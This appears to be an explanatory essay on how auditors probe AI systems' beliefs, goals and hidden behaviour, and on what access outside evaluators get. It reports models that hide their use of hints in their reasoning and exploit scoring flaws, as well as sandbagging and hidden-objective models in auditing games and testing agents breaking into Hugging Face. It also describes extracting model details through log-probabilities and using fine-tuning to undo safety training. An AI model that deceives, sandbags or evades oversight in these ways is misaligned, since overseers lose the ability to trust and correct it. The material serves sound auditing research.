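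A commenter, Veedrac, thought Armstrong had confused preferences with the numbers that represent them. A temperature scale can go up or down as things get hotter, and simplicity doesn't favour either, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, people really do prefer a happy life to one of agony, whatever function we use to describe this. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't describe us as having any specific set of preferences. It was enough for him that we have them by our own interpretation, provided we can get an AI system to interpret us the same way.

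Veedrac seems right that preferences can be real even if they can be described in several ways. But the temperature example also shows why Armstrong worries. A reversed scale does no harm to someone who knows that it is reversed. However, a machine told to heat a room by making the number as large as possible will cool it instead if the number goes down as the room warms. The machine has to learn the direction from somewhere. For preferences, Veedrac says many people know the direction because they feel the difference between pleasure and pain. An observer without such feelings would need a premise that connects something in our brains with liking.

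### Does a rock run the thermostat's program?

All of this assumes that we know which program the agent runs. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. Suppose a timer keeps a heater on for two minutes and off for the third. Over the same three minutes, a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we define "on" as "r₁ or r₂" and "off" as r₃, the rock has gone through the timer's states in the right order. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to the physical world rather than a feature of it.

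If that were true, there would be little point in asking which part of an agent's program is a belief. Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). The obvious reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. A timer started in a different state would have gone on differently, but the definition of "on" as "r₁ or r₂" covers only what the rock actually did.

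Chalmers found that this reply wasn't enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can meet the stronger condition for any automaton without inputs, since each dial setting can stand for a different starting state. Automata with inputs are more demanding, because the object must also produce the right outputs. But any object that produces them and keeps a record of its inputs can count as running every automaton with that behaviour. The record determines what state each automaton would be in, so we can define the object's states to match.

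He solved this by requiring more internal structure. The program's state has to be a list of variables, each variable has to have its own separate part of the object, and the parts have to affect one another as the program specifies. For the thermostat, one part must hold m1 and another m2, and if someone changes the second from 21 to 23, the heater must come on at 22. No rock meets this requirement, which resembles the strict form of causal abstraction that gives each variable its own block of a neural network. Both have the drawback that a network may spread one variable over many units.

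Chalmers's reply makes it reasonable to say that an object runs one program and not another. It doesn't help with the tags, because a device that meets his requirement for the thermostat's program has separate parts for m1 and m2 however we label them.

### Information and use

Philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content try to fill this gap. According to Chalmers, most of them rely on information, use or both. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. On the use principle, a state's content depends on what the state causes. For desires, this means that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

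Together they give the thermostat its usual labels. The number m1 rises and falls with the room's temperature, so it represents that temperature. If m1 is accurate, the thermostat's actions tend to keep the temperature from falling below m2, so m2 specifies its goal. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees Fahrenheit and have a goal of 70. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes", which he defines so that a system can have them without having a mind.

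The principles are structural assumptions too, but they are more general than a rule about how fast things change. Under them, the stored correction for the sensor also counts as a belief, even though it never changes, because it matches a fact about the sensor and the thermostat uses it to work out the temperature.

They leave other questions open. If the sensor hangs by a window, m1 correlates with the room's temperature and even more closely with the temperature by the window, and it isn't clear which temperature the belief is about. Chalmers notes that information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves the content indeterminate.

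An agent's surroundings also affect what its internal states represent. If someone moves the thermostat to an aquarium, m1 comes to represent the temperature of the water, though the program is the same. Many philosophers accept a similar point about people, based on another of Putnam's arguments. He imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water, and argued that the word "water" there refers to that substance. So an investigator with complete white-box knowledge might still not know what an agent's beliefs are about. Chalmers suggests that she could add facts about the environment to her evidence, or settle for descriptions that don't depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here".

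### Looking for beliefs and goals in neural networks

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a system that takes the algorithmic facts about an AI system and lists its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. During a chess game, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then a goal of making that move. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log also needs to show the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

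He found in 2025 that existing methods dealt much better with beliefs than with goals. One of these methods is probing, which trains a small separate model, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activations. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes on its activations to identify which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a probe read a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. The experiment therefore gave evidence that the activations carried information about the board and that the network used this information to choose its moves.

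To train such a probe, the researchers had to know where the pieces were. Goals can't be checked against a board, so training a probe for them would require examples in which researchers already knew the network's goals. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the concepts in advance, but Chalmers saw no clear evidence in published work that these autoencoders pick out goals. For example, one feature in a version of Anthropic's Claude was active when the model flattered people. This could mean that the model had the goal of flattering them, but people can flatter others without having that goal in mind.

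A model's written reasoning often states goals, as a thought log would, but Chalmers warns that such reasoning leaves things out and sometimes gives false reasons for the model's answer.

### Four criteria for beliefs

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) offers more precise standards for beliefs alone. It proposes four conditions that an internal representation in a language model should meet before we call it a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

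| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation marks sentences correctly as true or false where we would expect the model to know |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, as an agent relies on beliefs, to decide what to output |

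They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on language models. We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if she picks the one that happens, but a language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. They also thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, but this reason has weakened as companies have given models tools and longer tasks.

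Probes that rely on one criterion have done badly. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes had not found truth. They noticed that the data contained no negations, and when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

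Better data would help only up to a point, because researchers need sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, and most Westerners also believe those sentences and anyone can verify them online. A probe for either of these other properties would look just as accurate as a probe for truth.

Coherence doesn't require knowing what is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent agent that gives "even" a probability of 0.5 should also give "odd" 0.5. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2022, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. Many other things are coherent too, such as a consistent work of fiction or, roughly, a list of what most Westerners believe.

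Uniformity would let researchers read a model's beliefs about subjects on which the researchers themselves don't know the truth. The evidence for it was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true statements from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical criterion. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but the investigator would then have no single representation to read.

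Use is the hardest to test, because how a model uses a belief depends on its goals. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and an investigator changes its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it relied on the representation. But true beliefs also help a deceptive model, which may give quite different advice from an honest model with the same beliefs. The investigator therefore needs some idea of the model's goals to predict the effect of changing a belief. This is the planner-reward problem with beliefs in place of the planner.

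### Eliciting latent knowledge

The overlap between what is true and what people believe is central to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 ARC report. In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A good enough predictor would have to keep track of the theft to forecast what happens next, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

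ARC wanted to train a reporter, an addition to the system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The natural way to train it is to collect cases where people are confident of the answer and reward the reporter for agreeing with them. Two very different reporters would do well:

- a direct translator, which finds out what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into words;
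- a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and says that.

Both give the same answer whenever people are right. They differ when the camera has misled people, and ARC wanted a reporter for those cases.

A reporter trained on easy questions may not go on answering honestly when the questions get harder, though many machine-learning researchers would hope that it does. One reason is that the training answers will include mistakes. If people were fooled in 10 out of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator disagrees with 10 of the answers and a perfect simulator agrees with all of them, so training favours the simulator. Another reason is that a predictor that already models people could provide most of what the simulator needs. The translator may have more work to do, especially if the predictor represents the world in terms that are nothing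 like "diamond" and "vault".

In its report, ARC considers a series of training methods and, for each one, looks for a case in which it would fail. For example, developers could penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, in the hope that simulating a person takes more computation than translating the model's knowledge into an answer. This fails if the translation takes more.

One reporter reads the predictor's belief about the diamond, and the other uses the predictor's knowledge of people to predict their beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion can't distinguish the two reporters on questions that people get right. Their coherence and uniformity criteria may not help either, since a person's beliefs about a vault can be coherent too. Their use criterion looks more promising. If an investigator changes the predictor's representation of where the diamond is, its forecast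 for a pressure sensor under the diamond should change. If she changes its representation of what the guards believe, its forecast of what they will say should change, but its forecast for the sensor shouldn't. To run this test, she has to find both representations first, and the predictor has to forecast something that doesn't depend on what people think.

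## What does partial access to the internals add?

To test whether a reporter translates a predictor's knowledge or simulates a person, an investigator has to read and change the predictor's internal representations. Few people outside the company that built a model can do that. Outsiders are more likely to get partial access, such as the model's answers along with the probabilities behind them or the model's written reasoning.

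### Log-probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A tester with only black-box access sees the chosen token, but some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities.

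These log-probabilities make rare behaviour much easier to measure. Suppose a particular ten-token reply would reveal a password, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.25 given the tokens before it. The whole reply has a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. A tester who samples replies would have to draw about three million without seeing this one to show that its probability is no higher than that. If the service lets her score a reply she has written herself, she can add up ten log-probabilities instead. But the result covers only that exact wording, and the model may reveal the password in other words.

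Probabilities can also guide a search. With the combination lock, a tester can't tell when a wrong word is nearly right. But if a small change to a prompt raises the probability of a forbidden reply from one in a billion to one in a million, she knows she is getting closer, even though a few hundred sampled replies would look the same as before.

Scores also disclose something about the network's structure. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies the h activations of its final hidden layer, g(x), by a fixed table of weights W with one row for each token:

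$$z = W\,g(x)$$

A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden layer of width 2. If the hidden activations are a and b, the four tokens' scores are a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden activations | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The tester sees only the scores, but she can work out that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because only two hidden numbers produce all four scores. In general, the lists span at most h dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. She can therefore collect lists until new ones stop adding dimensions, and the number of dimensions is the width. (If her prompts don't exercise the whole layer, or some columns of W are redundant, it is only a lower bound.)

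Real services return log-probabilities rather than scores. A log-probability is the score minus a number that depends on the prompt but not the token, so she first subtracts one token's log-probability from all the others to cancel that number. The service also rounds its numbers, so no list is an exact combination of earlier ones, and she has to look for the point after which any extra dimensions are no larger than the rounding error.

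In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and others applied this idea to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they found that two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Services returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a chosen amount to any token's score. The researchers could raise a token's score until it appeared among them, then subtract the added amount. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Charnock and colleagues still cite the attack as a security risk of giving evaluators log-probabilities.

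The attack lets the tester recover W only up to a change of coordinates, because (WS⁻¹)(Sg(x)) gives the same scores as Wg(x) for any invertible matrix S. Kalman's linear systems have the same ambiguity. The tester learns how many numbers the last layer uses, but not what they mean or how the earlier layers compute them.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning but sometimes let evaluators read the original. According to Charnock and colleagues, reading the original can help evaluators distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. For example, when a model fails a chemistry question, its reasoning may show that it reached the right answer but withheld it.

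Written reasoning is still output, and it can leave things out, as Chalmers warned. But it is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses the reasoning as input when it produces the answer. An investigator who can edit the reasoning can check whether the answer depends on it. If she deletes a step and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on that step being written down.

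Researchers at Anthropic measured what models leave out of their written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very probably used the hint, so a complete account of its reasoning would have included it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the environments it mentioned this in its reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

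Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and its reasoning doesn't mention one. If the model mentions the hints it uses 25% of the time and never invents one, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 43\%.$$

If the reasoning does mention a hint, the chance rises to 100%. An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than silence.

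These percentages come from old models and may exaggerate the problem for complicated plans. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but one that has to keep track of thirty steps probably needs to write some of them down, though it may still leave out the incriminating ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) still listed as an open question whether reasoning relevant to subverting safeguards would be detectable in OpenAI's models.

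### Activations and gradients

An investigator who can read a model's activations on inputs she chooses can look for information that the model never mentions. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot will flatter its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only compare its replies to conservatives and liberals. If she can also read its activations, she can train a probe to predict from them which kind of user the chatbot is talking to. If no probe could do this, the chatbot would have no way to tailor its replies to the user's politics, even in conversations she hadn't tried.

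The argument is valid but hard to apply. A probe may fail because it was too weak, was applied to the wrong layer, or was tested on inputs that didn't activate the information. If the probe succeeds, the auditor still has to change the activations, as in the Othello experiment, to find out whether the model uses the information. Charnock and colleagues class the ability to change activations as white-box access and the ability to observe some of them as grey-box.

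Gradients help an investigator search for inputs that make a model fail. A small colour image might contain 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Without gradients, she could estimate the effect of each number by changing it slightly and querying the model again, which takes about 150,000 queries. With gradients, one pass backwards through the network gives all the effects. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of this calculation.

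However, gradients only describe small changes. The thermostat network's output is flat below 20 degrees and above 21, so its gradient with respect to the reading is zero there. An investigator who starts at 23 degrees can't tell from the gradient whether to raise or lower the reading to turn the heater on. A backdoor with a precise trigger could be just as hard to find.

Activations, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts, so an investigator can search for activations that cause a failure, without requiring that any text produce them. Casper and colleagues argue that withstanding such attacks gives stronger assurance about a model than withstanding bad prompts. But if an attack succeeds, the investigator still has to find out whether a real input could put the model in that state.

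### Fine-tuning

A model can have abilities that it normally refuses to use. Fine-tuning can bring these abilities out, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can therefore estimate what a thief or a customer with the same access could make it do.

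Suppose a model can't answer questions about a dangerous procedure, and someone trains it on a hundred answered questions. If it then answers those hundred, it may only have memorised the answers. If it also answers new questions whose answers weren't in the training examples and don't follow from them, it probably had the knowledge already. Failure is less informative, because better examples or longer training might have worked. Any result concerns the modified model, so it shows what the original could become, not what it does now.

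Fine-tuning on examples trains a model to imitate them. An evaluator who can also write the loss function can train the model towards other goals, for example by rewarding correct answers regardless of length or wording. Charnock and colleagues suggest this could reduce the risk of missing sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

### Training records and deployment logs

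Training data shows what a model could have learned. Casper and colleagues mention audits of widely used datasets that found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed. A model's answers alone could not have established that the images were in the data. But finding a text in the data doesn't show that the model learned from it. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that someone who can only query the model could easily detect a backdoor, even with the full dataset.

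Documentation mostly helps an evaluator choose and interpret her tests. If a model refuses to discuss explosives, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may show that it was instructed to. The developer's own test results can show her what still needs testing. But she often has to take such information on trust. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results.

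Logs are the best evidence of what an agent did on a particular occasion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider five possible causes of the incident in which a financial assistant promoted a fraudulent product:

- someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model;
- someone corrupted a document that the assistant consulted;
- a hidden instruction reached it through a prompt;
- the provider updated the model;
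- the checks on its transaction tool were too weak.

The advisory firm can investigate the corrupted document, the hidden instruction and the weak checks from its own records. It would need the provider's help to check the fine-tuning data. A regulator who can see only the inputs and outputs may have to build and study a substitute model that behaves similarly, and the findings would be much less certain.

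Some of the evidence disappears quickly. Activations exist only while the model is running, and companies rarely save them. Stored documents change, and a provider may replace the model without telling anyone. Replaying even a perfect record of the inputs may not reproduce the incident, because the model's output is partly random.

### The same access under different names

OpenAI has let paying customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API. Casper and colleagues cite this as a way to let people run a process on a model's weights without giving them the weights. In their scheme, this is white-box access or close to it, while Charnock and colleagues would call it grey-box. Under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition, an investigator who holds the data from past fine-tuning has part of white-box access.

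Fine-tuning is hard to place between black-box and white-box access. It uses gradients inside the network, so it is near white-box access if we classify access by what it does to the model. But the investigator gets only a model that behaves differently, so fine-tuning is nearer black-box access if we classify by what the investigator can see.

The term "black-box" is no clearer. Charnock and colleagues use it for an evaluator who can read the model's raw reasoning, switch off the safety filters, and test unfinished versions of the model as well as one never trained to refuse harmful requests. An ordinary customer also has black-box access but can learn far less. A report is more useful if it lists what the evaluators could do than if it only gives their access a label like "black-box".

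Charnock and colleagues also define access levels that combine model access with information and time. The first gives black-box access and minimal information. The second adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and fuller documentation, and the third adds activations, gradients and custom loss functions. They think developers could already provide the second level in January 2026. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

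Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead rank audits by how little the auditors have to take on trust. Their lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. This ranking is distinct from technical depth, because an auditor might have all of a model's weights and still have to trust the company that customers use that model.

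### What evaluators can demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so it is unclear whether this access would include them.

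Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the outside evaluators they bring in "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues argue that their first level of access is the minimum the Code requires. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses in that time, so a clean result is weak evidence that there are no hidden ones.

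### What evaluators have received

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and read the raw reasoning. This access can support claims about what the finished model does and can do, but not about what earlier versions did inside the company. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

The gap mattered in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

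METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the break-in from inside OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In its August report, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

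Records like these are good evidence of what the agents did. METR also drew a conclusion about the agents' goal, which was that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. To the extent that this conclusion rests on what the agents wrote, it is only as reliable as that writing and the AI agents that helped to read it.

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House accord. It included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

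Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators will observe training and speak with staff, but that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. This access could support conclusions about how Anthropic makes decisions as well as how its models behave, but readers may reasonably doubt whether a business partner would publish bad news.

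OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from the organisations' announcements and OpenAI's post, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Access | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? |
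| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | What misbehaviour in that run did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? |
| Goodfire | Model internals, studied with interpretability tools | How can OpenAI monitor and debug training? |

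This is much more than outsiders had before, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public conclusions will cover released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full report. Goodfire, whose work centres on the models' internals, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

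One claim Apollo has to assess is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. A single transcript could refute this, but confirming it would take records of nearly all internal use and a reliable way to search them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". If he is right, Apollo could still find subversion in that part, but it couldn't confirm the claim for OpenAI's models in general.

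OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

A separate project relied on internal data, without any access to a model's weights. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR interviews with staff, test scores for unreleased models and other data about its research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

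### Why developers withhold access

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to speed up too, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

Charnock and colleagues list other reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak a way round the safety filters, misuse a version of the model that never refuses, or carry know-how from one company to another. They also take up the time of staff who are trying to release a model. These drawbacks are real, but they don't all apply to every kind of access. Letting an evaluator read a system prompt or keep testing for another two weeks gives her little that would help her rebuild the model.

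For deeper access, Casper and colleagues suggest an API that runs an auditor's experiments on the developer's computers. She could write and debug them on a mock model that she can inspect fully, then submit them to run on the real one. Such an API needs careful design, because its outputs could reveal the weights even if it never returned them directly. If it returned enough different sets of a layer's activations, along with the product of each set and the layer's weights, she could solve for the weights with ordinary algebra.

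Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. Developers can give them accounts that expire, log what they open and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI systems to summarise material too sensitive to share, though an auditor would then have to trust the summaries. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors working under such rules would be a greater risk than a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

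## Does looking inside help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Deep access is hard for developers to give, so it matters how much more auditors find with it. An audit of an ordinary model is hard to score because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can discover it.

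In 2025, Samuel Marks and others ran a game in which four teams audited a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that audits can work, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from those of skill and luck, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

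### Looking for models that underperform

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team more access partway through a game. A red team prepared five language models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring at least ten percentage points lower on some test without a password in the input than with one. The other three were benign but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

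| Stage | Methods allowed | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes on activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second | Training the models as well, on up to 16 worked examples per test | 80 more | 2 of 5 |

An auditor who called every model benign would have got three right.

In the first stage, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models. It relied too much on transcripts and prompting. The sandbaggers' wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, while the benign models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes did better, correctly flagging one sandbagger on many of the tests, but they also gave false alarms, partly because of the double negatives. The truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested had also failed on negation. The team had contradictory evidence and no good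 way to check how far to trust the probes.

Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers to their full performance. However, training sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score wasn't proof that a model had been sandbagging. This is a problem for an auditor who has to say which model was sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to remove sandbagging can train every model. Training on tests where the models were already doing their best didn't work, so the auditor also needs some correct answers to the test she is worried about.

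The game doesn't isolate the effect of the extra access, because the same people studied the same five models in both stages and started the second with 160 hours of experience. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders and some other methods looked promising, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. The result also depends on how hard the red team tries. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked, although the blue team still missed one sandbagging model.

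### An AI agent as the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent, which can audit any number of models and start each audit with no memory of the previous one. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

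The agent could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Some tools were black-box:

- prefilling, where the agent writes the start of the model's reply and the model has to continue from there;
- user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own;
- text completion, where the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation;
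- summaries of conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had already held with the model.

The first three also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs and collected all the results.

The white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens treats activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the last layer and reads off the words they would produce. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary language. Two other tools used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty.

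| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The value of the white-box tools depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and on how strongly it resisted confessing:

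| Source of the behaviour | Resistance to confessing | Average result with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Lower | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Example conversations | Lower | About the same (both near 34%) |
| Documents describing it | Higher | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Higher | 3.8 points worse |

Results varied widely between the tools behind these averages. In the easiest group, steering towards honesty was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. That is a real improvement on 40.2%, but scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. In the hardest group, with example conversations and higher resistance, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

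The comparison isn't quite fair to the white-box tools. Without scaffolding, the black-box tools were no better than chat, and the white-box tools had no equivalent scaffolding. Three of the white-box tools gave the agent results from the same 50 general prompts every time, so it couldn't examine activations on inputs it chose. Much of the gap between 35% and 58% may therefore come from trying many varied inputs, which an auditor could also do while recording activations. Text completion also has an advantage on models trained on documents, because continuing a document resembles their training task.

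### Why good evidence can go to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surfaced good evidence didn't always help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. Suppose a tool surfaces good evidence about 80% of models, but the agent uses it in only a third of its audits and interprets it correctly half of the time. The tool then leads to the answer in only

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 13\%$$

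of audits.

Each of these losses occurred in the experiments. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent had the ordinary text-completion tool, it never used the tool. When it had prefilling, it often made the model start with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often admits to misbehaviour it doesn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only had chat, and they missed some behaviours they would probably have found by asking.

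Even when the agent looked at the right evidence, it could fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. A person who already knew the answer would see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. It had the same trouble with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

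When the evidence did give the agent a useful lead, it could greatly improve the agent's success rate. On one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features suggested asking about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

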